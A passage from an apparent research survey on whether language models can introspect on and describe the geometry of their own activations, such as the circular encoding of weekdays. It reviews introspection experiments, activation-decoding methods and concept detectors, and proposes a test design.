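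Singh and colleagues first re-examined an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, who labelled sentences according to where each one's activation lay along a direction inside the model. After seeing labelled examples, the model could predict the labels of new sentences, apparently from knowledge of its own activations. But Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers did at least as well using only the word vectors from before the first layer. In another version of the task, they broke the link between the labels and the meaning of the sentences, and the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the more common label.

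The same mistake is possible with the weekday circle. A model could correctly describe where its activation for "Thursday" lies relative to the one for "Friday" using only the two words and the order of the days of the week. Its description would match the geometry without being based on any information about the geometry.

Their second target is concept injection, which does meet the condition of privileged access because the text stays the same. They object that Lindsey's trials were either normal or injected, so "my activations were altered" and "something is unusual" were true in exactly the same trials. They added "gaslight" trials, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept but its activations were left unchanged.

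Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B broadly reproduced Lindsey's result when they had to choose between an injected thought and no injected thought, but they also often reported an injected thought in gaslight trials. When the researchers added a third answer, that someone had manipulated the text, Llama performed close to chance and mostly reported an injection, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also failed to distinguish the two kinds of manipulation. One would expect these results from models that detect unusual states without identifying how they arose.

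Even a model that could tell them apart might not be introspecting in the strong sense. Singh and colleagues describe a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation exceeds a certain length. That report could be accurate and grounded even though the rule doesn't represent the activation as its own state. They therefore want evidence from inside the network of a separate process that monitors other representations.

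Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly can itself be introspection. Under Lindsey's criteria, a report qualifies if it depends on an internal change, doesn't come from the model's own earlier output, and isn't a direct translation of the change into words. Zou and colleagues also replaced words in the list with the names of concepts, without injecting anything. The models rarely reported those positions, so an odd word in the text was not enough to produce the effect, at least in their task. Lederman and Mahowald add that people may also notice that something is unusual and then make up an explanation of what it was.

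Singh and colleagues accept that a model could monitor its states without knowing whether the text or an intervention had caused them. Failing the gaslight test therefore doesn't prove that these models lack introspection. The results may also not apply to Claude, which the researchers couldn't test because outsiders have no access to its activations. The gate features in Gemma are a first step towards the kind of evidence the researchers ask for, but it's unclear whether those features represent the model's own state or merely react to unusual activations.

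The critique refutes the claim that a correct "yes" shows a model inspecting its own activations, but it doesn't undermine the evidence that some reports depend on internal changes. The disagreement matters less for the weekday circle than for introspection in general, because a report that "something is unusual" wouldn't tell us which day the model represents or how it represents the days.

### No question about shape

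The studies asked for quite different things, and success at one task is poor evidence about another.

| Study | What the model had to report | Type of self-description |
|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | How it added two numbers | Account of computation |
| *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* | Why it made a choice | Account of its decision criteria |
| Lindsey; Lederman and Mahowald; *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | Whether there was an injected concept, and which one | Detection of a change, plus a content report |
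| *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* | Its trained preferences | Report of a learned tendency |
| Zou and colleagues; Rubin and colleagues | Which word or sentence had changed | Location of a change |
| Ferrara | Whether, where and in what way its processing had changed | Detection, location and type of change |
| Singh and colleagues | Whether a change came from the text or the activations | Detection and source of a change |
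| Geiping | Experts, probabilities and readings from particular layers | Individual facts about processing |

None of these studies asked a model for the shape of an encoding. Zou and colleagues asked about positions in a text, and a model can identify the sixth word without any information about where that word's activation lies relative to others. Geiping's twelve types of question come closest to asking about format, but the answers are expert numbers, tokens, percentages, amounts of uncertainty or layer numbers. Ji-An and colleagues used positions in activation space, but only along one direction at a time, and the model could work out the labels from the text. No task required a model to combine the positions of several activations, as describing the weekday circle would.

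## Whether a model could describe the shape of its own encoding

Saying "my weekdays lie on a circle" because they do is harder for a model than reporting a single thought, but there are ways a model could do it.

### One activation has no shape

Write φ for the map from each day to the activation that represents it, so that φ(Thursday) is the activation for Thursday. The sentence "my weekdays lie on a circle" is about φ as a whole, because it says how far apart its seven values are. On a circle of radius r, two days that are k steps apart are separated by

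2r sin(πk/7),

which is 0.87r for neighbours, 1.56r for days two apart and 1.95r for days three apart. Seven days have 21 such distances, and a single activation determines none of them.

To see why this matters, number the days d from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, pick any vector v, and imagine a second model with the map

φ′(d) = φ(Thursday) + (d − 3)v.

The second model's weekdays lie on a straight line, but its activation for Thursday is the same as the first model's. A process that reads only this activation will produce the same description of the encoding's shape in both models, so the description fails Lindsey's test of grounding. "I am thinking of Thursday" doesn't have this problem, because it concerns only one value of φ.

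The model's weights produce all seven activations, so information about the arrangement might also reach a description through the weights. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* is a partial precedent. The study trained a 32-billion-parameter model to choose on behalf of 100 fictional characters, such as Gregor Samsa buying a washing machine. Each character cared to a different degree about five attributes, such as noise and price. No single choice reveals all five preferences, and no training text stated them. Late in training, the preferences the model reported correlated at 0.83 with those its choices implied. A model can therefore report some facts about how it treats many different inputs. But the trained model needed those preferences to make its choices, whereas a model can answer questions about weekdays without storing any summary of how their activations are arranged.

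### Seven activations in one prompt

A prompt that lists all seven days puts seven activations within reach of attention. An attention head decides how much to read from an earlier position by calculating a score,

s = hᵢᵀ M hⱼ,

where hᵢ is the activation at the current position, hⱼ is the one at the earlier position, and M is a matrix learned in training. If M keeps only the plane of the weekday circle, the score for two days k steps apart is r² cos(2πk/7). This is 0.62r² for neighbours, −0.22r² for days two apart and −0.90r² for days three apart, so the scores rank the days by how close they are on the circle. Attention only looks backwards, but seven days in a row still allow 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 21 comparisons, one for every pair.

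The model also has layers left in which to use the result. Gupta and colleagues found the circle at the weekday's token after layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B, which leaves 30 layers. In *Learning Spectral Methods by Transformers*, He, Cao and colleagues (2025) proved that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can calculate the principal components of its input vectors. Their construction repeatedly multiplies a random vector by a matrix built from the inputs, which turns it towards the direction of greatest variation. It then removes that direction and repeats the process to find the next component. Finding k components with τ rounds of multiplication takes 2τ + 4k + 1 layers, so finding three components with eight rounds would take 29 layers.

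This proves that suitable weights exist for a simplified transformer, which may need an enormous number of attention heads. The guarantee also weakens when two components are almost equally strong, as they are for points on a circle. The repeated multiplication would still find the right plane, but the two directions it picked within that plane would be arbitrary.

Training can produce at least part of this ability. In *Attention-based PCA*, Maulen-Soto and Boyer (2026) proved that training a single simplified attention layer to rebuild random vectors from one another aligns its weights with the leading principal component. One component isn't enough for weekdays, because it flattens their circle onto a line.

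A model that had found the plane would still have to turn the arrangement of seven points into the word "circle", and ordinary training text offers little practice at that. Lepori and colleagues' results on grids are discouraging, since the models they tested mostly failed to use a shape in their own activations for any new task.

### Four routes to the same sentence

A model could write "my weekdays lie on a circle" based only on calendar facts from its training data, because the week repeats. For Llama 3.1 8B, that description gets the order of the days right, but the model would write the same sentence if its weekdays lay on a line. A correct answer can come from the words alone, as with the sentence labels that Singh and colleagues re-examined. In a second task of this kind, Llama 3 70B was 46% accurate at predicting which of three labels described its own activations, while a classifier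 that received only the word vectors for two names, such as "France" and "Rome", was 50% accurate.

The model's description of the circle could also come from a published paper in its training data. It would then be accurate if the model resembled those in the paper, and many models do resemble each other. *Convergent Evolution* found number patterns with periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model it examined, so a sentence about GPT-2 may well be true of a newer model. More generally, *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that models' self-descriptions fit other models about as well. These self-descriptions were also very consistent, with reliabilities of 0.8 to 0.95, so a consistent self-description may still be generic.

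A third possibility is that the model judges how similar the days are and infers a loop from its judgements. Such a description could be grounded if the judgements depend on the activations, but they might depend on facts about the calendar instead. Judgements are also an imprecise guide to activations. In the word-choice study by Schiekiera and colleagues, similarities between nouns based on a model's choices had an average correlation of 0.43 with similarities between its activations. The average of the other seven models' activations was a better guide, with a correlation of 0.74.

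Finally, the model could use the activations themselves, by comparing them through attention or by drawing on its weights. If it compares the seven activations without writing anything down, it is using this route, not the previous one, even if the calculation is similar.

| Source of the description | Accurate? | Grounded? | Internal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | Yes, for the order of the days | No | No, the encoding has no influence |
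| Published papers | If the model resembles those in the papers | No | No, the encoding has no influence |
| Own similarity judgements | Roughly | If the judgements depend on the activations | Not if the model writes the judgements down first |
| Activations | If the model reads them correctly | Yes | Yes |

A natural control, like Song's comparison of nearly identical models, is to ask another model the same question. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) applies this control to temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. A model writes a sentence and judges whether its temperature was high or low, and other models judge the same from the prompt and sentence. For weekdays, this control would be too strict, because other models have much the same circle and could describe it correctly without access to the first model's internals.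 Researchers would need a model whose encoding differs from what the calendar and published papers suggest, and from other models' encodings.

### A test that would separate the four routes

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether a model's description matches the shape of its encoding. The design below is a proposal, though other researchers have tried several of its parts.

The test question would be "Which two days are closest to Monday in your activations?" There are 15 possible pairs, so the model is less likely to guess correctly than if it were asked whether the shape is a circle. The prompt would list the days in random order, and the model would have to answer before writing anything else. The visible text would be the same in every condition, as in the experiments by Zou and colleagues.

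Counting the days in threes gives a different order: Monday, Thursday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Tuesday, Friday and back to Monday. In one experiment, researchers would rearrange the model's activations into this order while keeping its answers the same. In another, they would keep the activations the same but train the model to judge days as similar if they are neighbours in the new order. In both, the model should still answer calendar questions correctly, because if it learned that Thursday comes after Monday, it would have a new calendar to guess from.

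In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) studied small networks with one hidden layer that decide whether exactly one of two inputs is on. They found that networks could compute exactly the same function with almost uncorrelated geometries, or different functions with very similar geometries. For example, adding a neuron that has no effect on the output can change the geometry without changing the function. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) had already proved in *Not all solutions are created equal* that such mismatches between function and geometry can occur in linear networks, which are simpler. How far these results extend to large language models is unknown.

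#### Changing the geometry

Editing the training text might not change the geometry enough, since Karkada and colleagues found that the month circle survived the removal of every sentence that mentioned two months. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, describes a more direct method. If the next layer multiplies an activation h by a matrix W, choose any invertible matrix D and set

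h′ = Dh and W′ = WD⁻¹.

Then W′h′ = Wh, so the output is the same. When Cain did this to a small network that recognises handwritten digits, every prediction stayed the same, but about 28% of each image's nearest neighbours changed. For weekdays, D could swap the activations for Tuesday and Thursday.

Unfortunately, this method leaves the next layer with exactly what it had before, so every later output stays the same, including the model's description of itself. Even a model with perfect access to its activations would therefore appear to have none. This also limits what anyone can expect a model to report, because it can't report a change in shape that makes no difference to any later layer.

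Researchers would therefore have to preserve the answers about days while leaving the self-descriptions free to change. They could retrain the model to minimise

Σ_d |h(d) − φ(π(d))|² + β Σₓ KL(p_old(x), p_new(x)).

The first sum moves each day's activation h(d) to its new place on the circle, where π(d) is the day that used to be there. This sum should cover many layers, because otherwise the model could restore the old order in the next layer. The second sum penalises changes in the model's answers to a set of questions x, such as the 49 weekday questions that Wurgaft and colleagues used and a range of similarity judgements. KL measures how much two probability distributions differ, and β sets the weight of the second sum. No training question would be about the model itself.

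In the other, simpler experiment, researchers would freeze the weights up to a chosen layer and train only the later layers to give the new similarity judgements. The frozen layers would produce the same activations as before for any given text.

#### Facts that no calendar reveals

These two experiments don't distinguish a model that knows the calendar from one that has read the papers. Numbers can help, because a model couldn't infer from the calendar that it encodes them with periods of 2, 5 and 10. Researchers can also change the periods. When *Convergent Evolution* trained small transformers on sums written in base 15, the remainders that a probe could read from their activations were those from division by 3, 5 and 15. The last column of the table assumes a model whose number encoding has been changed in this way while its answers stay the same.

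| Source of the description | Monday's neighbours after the activations change | Monday's neighbours after the similarity judgements change | Periods after the number encoding changes to 3, 5 and 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | Sunday and Tuesday | Sunday and Tuesday | No clear answer |
| Published papers | Sunday and Tuesday | Sunday and Tuesday | 2, 5 and 10 |
| Own similarity judgements | Sunday and Tuesday | Thursday and Friday | 10, perhaps with 2 and 5 |
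| Activations | Thursday and Friday | Sunday and Tuesday | 3, 5 and 15 |

A model could still guess the periods from the fact that people count in tens, since 2 and 5 are factors of 10. If its training included sums in base 15, it could infer 3, 5 and 15 in the same way. Periods that arise by chance would make a better test because they are harder to guess. *Convergent Evolution* found such periods in transformers trained to add numbers below 1,000, where the pattern depended on the random seed. Those transformers can only add, so researchers would have to build equally arbitrary periods into a model that can answer questions. Grids that a model learns from a prompt are also arbitrary, but the model can infer their layout from the text.

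The researchers would also have to decide in advance what "period" means. *Convergent Evolution* compared a transformer with an LSTM, an older type of network. The LSTM's activations had a stronger pattern of period 10, but a linear probe could not read a number's last digit from them. It usually could from the transformer's activations. "My numbers repeat every ten" would therefore be true of both networks if it means that the activations have a pattern of period 10, but true only of the transformer if it means that a linear probe can usually read the last digit.

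### Checking the design against a standard of evidence

*What Would Falsify It?*, a September 2026 proposal, sets a standard for claims that a model's explanation draws on the real cause of its answer. Every intervention I needs a control I₀ that resembles it as closely as possible but carries no information about the cause in question. If Δ is the size of an effect, the evidence is

Δ(I) − Δ(I₀).

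The study gave models multiple-choice questions along with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This made three models 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to choose that option, but at most 6.4% of their explanations mentioned the expert. In Llama 3.2 3B, directions in the activations predicted very accurately which option the expert had named. Removing these directions had a small effect on the explanation, though a larger one than removing random directions with similar geometry. However, removing directions fitted in the same way to scrambled labels had 61 to 76% as much effect. The standard requires less than half, so the result does not establish that the explanation used the expert's choice.

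The weekday test needs a similar control. If a retrained model names Thursday and Friday, it may be reading its activations, or the retraining may have damaged it so that it names odd pairs of days. Researchers could retrain many models in the same way, each with a different circular order of the days, and compare every description with the model's own order and with the orders of the others. There are 360 such orders, counting mirror images as one. If the models named the right neighbours for their own order in 30% of trials, and their answers fit another model's order in 8%, the evidence for access would be the 22-point difference.

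The standard also requires researchers to report the actual size of each intervention. A smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B, passed the study's test on one measure, but the real intervention changed its activations about 3 times as much as one control and 12 times as much as the other. In the weekday test, some orders would require larger movements than others, so researchers should measure how far each model's activations move and how much its answers change.

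In the study, changing the option that the expert named also changed whether the expert agreed with the model's answer, so the study could not separate these two influences. Rearranging the weekday activations could cause a similar problem by altering similarity judgements that the retraining didn't cover. The description might then follow the new geometry only because the judgements did. Researchers should therefore check the retrained models with new similarity questions.

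If the descriptions don't follow the activations, we can conclude only that access is "not established" under the standard. A model with some access to its activations could still answer "Sunday and Tuesday", because its later layers may have learned to preserve the old answers by translating the new arrangement back into the old one, much as W′ does in Cain's method.

Evidence from inside the model would help with such ambiguous results. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* compared 32 pairs of models. Both models in each pair made choices that closely followed a character's preferences, but only one described those preferences accurately. The study estimated how much each part of a model's added weights contributed to choosing and to describing. On a scale where 1 means identical, the two sets of contributions had an average similarity of 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the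 others, so the groups differed on a measure that doesn't require reading the descriptions. For weekdays, researchers could check whether the parts of the model that arrange the seven activations also influence its descriptions of them.

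## Models trained to put activations into words

Ordinary training gives a model little practice at describing its own activations, so some researchers train models specifically to describe activations. They take a vector from inside one model, feed it to a second model (often a copy of the first) as if it were a word, and train the second model to write a description of it. Whether the second model could describe the weekday circle depends on which vectors it receives and on the descriptions it learned from.

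### A vector in place of a word

The vectors that enter a language model's first layer don't have to come from words. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) used this to ask a model what a vector v means, putting v itself where a word would normally be. They use "target" for the model that v comes from and "explainer" for the model that writes the answer.

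Training requires correct answers, which Li and colleagues obtained from existing interpretability methods. Let T(M, q) be the answer that such a method gives to question q about the target M. Training adjusts the explainer to minimise

−E_q [ log p(T(M, q) | q) ],

where p is the probability the explainer gives to that answer and E_q is the average over questions. Models learn from ordinary text in the same way, by making the next words more probable. The target itself stays fixed. An explainer that starts as a copy of the target is therefore no longer quite the same model after training, and Li and colleagues use "self-explaining" in this looser sense.

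They trained explainers on separate sets of questions:

- **Features.** What kind of text activates the vector v? If v responds to "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good answer is "city names". The vectors came from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B. The answers came from Neuronpedia, an online catalogue in which a language model has labelled each vector after seeing text that activates it.
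- **Patching.** The explainer reads "Paris is the capital of" and receives a vector from a run on "Rome is the capital of". It predicts whether patching this vector into the target at a given place would change the target's answer, and to what.
- **Hints.** The target answers a multiple-choice question that includes a hint such as "The answer is B". The explainer predicts whether removing the hint would change the answer, and to what. It receives no vector.

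Training raised Qwen3 8B's rate of completely correct answers about itself from 5.0% to 64.0% on patching questions and from 8.9% to 83.4% on hint questions.

### What the scores for features measure

The explainer described dictionary vectors it had not seen in training, and GPT-4.1-mini rated each description's similarity to the catalogue's label from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. The average, multiplied by 100, was 76.2 when Llama 3.1 8B described its own features and 70.3 when Qwen3 8B described Llama's features. A related but imprecise description earns partial credit, so these scores aren't percentages of correct answers.

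Full activations have no catalogue labels, so Li and colleagues used a different measure. Another language model, the "simulator", reads the description and predicts how strongly each token in some sample text will match the vector v. The true match is the dot product of v and the activation at that token. The score is the correlation between predicted and true matches, again multiplied by 100. Llama 3.1 8B scored 49.7 and Qwen3 8B scored 21.1.

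The drop from 76.2 to 49.7 therefore doesn't mean that Llama's descriptions got worse. On dictionary vectors, its simulator score was only 45.1.

| Explainer of Llama 3.1 8B | Similarity to labels, dictionary vectors | Simulator score, dictionary vectors | Simulator score, full activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 42.7 | 46.9 |
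| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 |
| Label of the most similar training vector | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B without this training | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 |

The last row shows the best of five attempts, with the vector scaled by a different amount each time. Even without training, Llama described its full activations better than the trained Qwen did.

The catalogue's labels scored 43.3 with the simulator, slightly below the descriptions from the explainer trained on them. Some of those labels are wrong. For example, one vector responds to phrases like "rather than", but the catalogue labels it as being about technical terms. The explainer correctly wrote that it marks comparisons or contrasts. When Li and colleagues checked 100 descriptions that GPT-4.1-mini had rated 0, they judged only about 27% to be clear errors by the explainer. Most of the rest came from poor labels, mistaken ratings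 or vectors that are almost never active.

### Decoders that answer questions

A decoder is more useful if it can answer questions that its training didn't cover. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models to answer free-form questions about one or more activations. The prompt contains a placeholder token for each activation. After the second layer, the activation h at a placeholder becomes

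h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖,

where v is the inserted vector and ‖v‖ is its length. This gives every inserted vector the same length as the activation already there, so vectors from different layers arrive at a comparable strength.

The training set had about a million examples of three types. Some were questions about the instructions a model had received, such as what tone it should adopt. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review was positive. In the third type, the oracle received activations from up to 20 consecutive tokens and had to predict the text just before or after them.

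The oracles could then find information that was not in the text. In one test, models had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. An oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used activations. Its training had included no activations from models trained to keep a secret.

An oracle can also succeed without learning anything beyond the text. It might reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) calls this text inversion. For example, an oracle that recovered the words "three days after Monday" could work out "Thursday" itself, even if the target model hadn't yet done so.

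To discourage this, Bauer and colleagues took passages of a model's written reasoning and split each in two. The oracle received activations from the first part and answered questions about the second, which was hard to guess from the first part's words. They also supplied activations from five neighbouring layers. With these changes and two smaller ones, the score on their benchmark rose from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. The oracles still often invented details.

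### Decoders that have to rebuild the activation

Other decoders learn mainly without labels. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a target model together. The verbaliser turns an activation h into a text z, and the reconstructor turns z back into an activation R(z). Training minimises the average of

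‖h − R(z)‖²,

so a text is good if the reconstructor can recover the activation from it. The two models first practise on summaries, written by Claude, of the text that led up to each activation. The finished systems recovered 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations.

Researchers can use a verbaliser's text to steer a model in predictable ways. When Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, the verbaliser's text at the end of the first line suggested that Claude planned to rhyme with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the text, changed the related rhymes to match, and converted the original and edited texts back into activations. When they steered Claude along the difference between the two, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though the steering worked only about half the time.

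The texts also contain false details. Given a passage about a dynasty, a verbaliser may name a king whom the passage never mentions. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured how much such details affect reconstruction. The true description rebuilt an activation better than descriptions of other conversations did in all 320 comparisons. It did better than versions of itself with a single false claim only 60.2% of the time (standard error 6.7 points, chance 50%). A description can therefore identify an activation while getting a particular fact wrong.

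In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) changed the objective so that a description has to capture the distribution of activations it fits rather than identify a single one. This limited the growth of invented details during training. But the distribution of activations that fit "Thursday" still concerns only one day, and its spread doesn't show where Thursday lies relative to the other six.

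### What these decoders learn to say

Nearly all of these training labels describe content, meaning the topic of a text, its tone or the inputs that activate a vector. The answers to the patching questions are an exception, because they describe what a vector does. No label describes how several activations are arranged.

A catalogue of dictionary vectors might label one vector in the plane of the weekday circle "mentions of Thursday" and its neighbour "mentions of Friday". An explainer could learn every such label perfectly without ever using the word "circle".

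Layers are another obstacle, because a format description has to specify which layer's weekday circle it refers to. When Li and colleagues removed the layer number from the feature question, 77.3% of the tokens in the explainer's descriptions stayed the same, and 75.2% stayed the same when they gave a wrong layer number. Ignoring the layer does little harm if "city names" means much the same at every layer, but it would be a serious weakness in a description of shape.

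Scoring descriptions by how well an activation can be rebuilt from them doesn't reward describing its format either. To rebuild the activation for Thursday, a reconstructor needs the day and something about the context. "The weekdays lie on a circle" is equally true of all seven days, so it doesn't help distinguish them. The reconstructor is also a trained copy of the target model, so the word "Thursday" alone may be enough for it to produce roughly the right point on the circle.

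In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found signs that this training can discard information. They tested whether descriptions reveal when a book was written. Performance improved early in training and then declined, even as reconstruction kept improving. They suggest that the date dropped out of the descriptions because it contributed too little to reconstruction.

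That is also the closest any of these studies comes to testing a decoder on dates. The excerpts dated from 1700 to 1920, and the answer was one of three eras. In another test, the decoder had to choose a blogger's age group, also from three options. A third used mathematics problems that the target had to answer immediately, and checked whether the description mentioned a plausible way to solve them. A model might encode years or ages along a line or curve, but a decoder can name the right era even if the years lie on a circle or in three separate clusters.

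The decoders that write short phrases don't fill the gap either. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) compares its method with one of these, Oracle Lens, by checking whether each can name the intermediate concept needed to complete a sentence, which is again a test of content.

### Seven vectors and a label for their shape

Li and colleagues' training objective would allow labels that describe shape, because the labels can come from any method that answers a question about the target. Researchers could collect activations for many concepts and use the distances between them to label each set of activations as a loop, an open curve or separate clusters.

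The label has to come from the activations themselves, for instance by checking whether the last value is as close to the first as neighbouring values are to each other. Researchers can't infer it from the type of curve they fit, because some, such as Wurgaft and colleagues, decide in advance whether the curve closes.

To learn from shape labels, the decoder would need the activations for all seven days of the week at once, because one activation doesn't determine a shape. If it received only the activation for Thursday and had to answer "circle", it could learn only to associate days of the week with that word. Activation Oracles already accept several vectors, and supplying more can help. On questions about why a model was about to change its mind, Bauer and colleagues raised an oracle's average score from 1.26 to 2.10 out of 5 by giving it activations from the last 50 tokens instead of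 only the last one.

Other decoders combine activations before reading them, which could destroy the shape the activations form. Bazzani and Mossing tried giving their system the average of up to 256 activations. The average of seven evenly spaced points on a circle is the circle's centre, and many other arrangements have the same average. Their main system instead adds a weighted mixture of earlier activations to the one it describes. This gives it some information from other positions, but it still has to reconstruct only one activation.

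Scaling the vectors can also distort the shape. The formula for Activation Oracles keeps each vector's direction but discards its length, so v, 2v and 3v become identical. A concept that the target encodes as distance along a single direction would collapse to a point. The weekday circle would keep its shape if its seven activations have about the same length, because the formula would then scale them all by about the same factor.

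Even with suitable vectors, a decoder could recognise the seven days and answer "circle" because weeks repeat. Researchers could prevent this by editing the vectors before inserting them. They could put the seven activations on a line, or on a circle in a different order, without changing anything outside the circle's plane. A decoder that compares the vectors would then change its answer, but one that relies on the names of the days would not. This is much easier than retraining the target to rearrange its weekdays, because the target doesn't have to run on the edited activations. The test should also include concepts and shapes not in the training set. Following Denamganaï's result, it should offer answers that differ in a single claim, such as "circle" and "line".

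No one seems to have trained a decoder to describe a model's geometry in English, but it looks feasible. The distances between the seven weekday representations are simple to calculate, and the decoder would have thousands of examples to learn from. Its descriptions could be grounded in the target model's activations, but training the decoder would not make the target any better at describing its own representations of the weekdays.

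To turn this into self-description, researchers would have to train the target to report on activations from its own run, as Geiping did for experts. Such training also changes the model, so they would have to keep remeasuring the shape during training. Belinda Li, the first author of the explainer study, discusses this problem in the essay *Introspective Interpretability*. Li also lists an open problem, which is whether training a model on one kind of question, such as questions about features, helps it answer another kind. Until someone shows that it does, there is little reason to expect a model trained on content to describe format.

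### Does a model understand its own activations best?

Li and colleagues' main claim, which they call the privileged access hypothesis, is that a model trained to explain its own computations does so more accurately than another model trained to explain them. Their results favour self-explanation on all three kinds of question. But models closely related to the target (the model being explained) did just as well on features. Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 77.0 and 77.1 for similarity to the labels, compared with 76.2 for the target's own copy. When the target was Gemma 2 9B, its instruction-tuned version scored 57.1 and its own copy scored 43.5.

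The advantage apparently comes from the similarity between the explainer's activations and the target's, which lets the explainer read the vectors with little translation. This explanation is more specific than shared architecture, which a sceptic might propose instead of self-knowledge. Llama 3.1 70B has much the same architecture as the target but is larger, so its vectors have a different length and an extra matrix has to translate between the two models. With a randomly initialised matrix, it scored 12.6 on full activations. The score rose to 33.8 when Li and colleagues first trained the matrix to match the two models' activations on ordinary text. By one measure, Llama 3 8B's activations are 97% similar to the target's, and Qwen3 8B's are 0.1% similar.

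A useful control would be a model with the target's architecture and training data but a different random initialization, because it might use different directions for the same concepts. If it did as badly as Qwen, architecture couldn't explain the advantage.

On patching questions, most of the self-explainers' advantage over the other model doesn't depend on reading the vector. Li and colleagues trained some self-explainers without the vector, and these still outperformed the other model. The table shows the percentage of answers that were completely correct.

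| Target | Its own copy | Its own copy, without the vector | The other model, with the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 64.0 | 59.9 | 54.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.6 | 45.2 | 41.7 |

A copy of the target probably has an advantage here because it tends to give the same answers as the target, whether or not it can inspect the target's activations. The same applies to the hint experiment, where a copy of Qwen3 8B was right about Qwen in 83.4% of cases and Llama was right about Qwen in 58.1%. The copy could in effect answer the question without the hint and report the result. In Li's essay, privileged access requires a comparison with a model that has equal resources and access to the target's inputs and outputs, so that it could run the same simulation. The hint experiment doesn't meet that standard, because Llama saw the question but couldn't run Qwen on it.

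Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, found no such advantage in a broader test of behaviour. They looked for surprising behaviour in ordinary conversations and edited the prompts to find its causes. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies when the function's parameters were called "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 with "a" and "b". The researchers then trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to predict whether such edits would change their own behaviour and each other's. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other model predicted its own.

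This conflicts most directly with the hint result, since both experiments concern how a change to the prompt would affect the target. The results may differ because the questions in the newer study come after a transcript of the target's reply. Both models can therefore see what the target did, which reduces the benefit of being able to simulate it. The newer study doesn't test whether a model is better at describing its own vectors, so it doesn't contradict the result for features.

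Earlier evidence is also mixed. Singh and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Binder and colleagues in which models predicted their own behaviour better than other models trained on the same information could predict it. Singh's team points out that a model could do this by simulating its own answer, without representing anything about its internal states. According to Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, Binder's team found no such advantage when the questions involved hints.

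A model's advantage in explaining its own vectors may matter less for describing the weekday circle than for describing what a single vector means. Labeling a vector "Thursday" requires information about what that direction represents in the target model, whereas recognizing that seven vectors form a ring requires only the distances between them, which don't change when the axes are rotated. An unrelated model could therefore describe the circle as well as a copy of the target.

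## What white-box concept detection needs

Unlike a decoder, which has to put an activation into words, a white-box detector only has to return yes or no. We may need such detectors precisely because models can't describe shapes like the weekday circle, but that depends on what a detector requires. We can mostly determine this by stating the task formally.

### What makes a detector work

Wu and colleagues write a detector as

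Ψ(h) = ŷ,

where h is an activation and ŷ is a label for whether a concept is present. In practice, most detectors calculate a score s(h) and answer yes if it exceeds a threshold. Researchers then compare the answers with known labels, on texts they didn't use to build the detector.

Probes need to be tested on new texts because they can memorise their training examples. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026), linear probes for bracket nesting depth were at least 99% accurate on their training examples but only 53 to 57% accurate on new ones, where guessing would be about 9% accurate. Probes for indentation were more than 94% accurate on new examples. Linear probes can therefore read indentation reliably from these models' activations, but bracket depth only in part.

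An accurate detector needs the activations to contain the information in a form it can read, but it doesn't need the model to describe anything. For a given text, the activation at layer 19 depends only on the first 19 layers. If someone replaced the weights in all later layers with random numbers, the model could no longer answer questions about weekdays or about itself, but a detector at layer 19 would return the same labels.

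The choice of labels determines what a detector detects. The labels in Wu's benchmark record whether a text expresses a concept. LeVi, David and Fomin (2026), in *Unsupervised Features Mining via Activation Geometry*, instead asked models whether each of about 1,800 prompts was malicious and trained a classifier to predict the model's answer from its activations. Where the model's answer disagreed with the dataset's label, the classifier agreed with the model in 69% of cases for Llama 3.1 8B and 74% for Gemma 2 9B. Training on the model's answers should produce this agreement, and the classifier was weak overall, but the result shows that detecting whether a prompt is malicious is different from detecting whether the model judges it malicious.

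A claim that the model uses the concept also needs evidence from interventions, because a direction that detects a concept well can be almost useless for producing it. In AxBench, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, linear probes were among the best detectors, but steering with the probes' directions produced outputs that scored 0.098 on a scale from 0 to 2. A filter that only flags texts about a topic doesn't need this evidence.

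### A detector for Thursday

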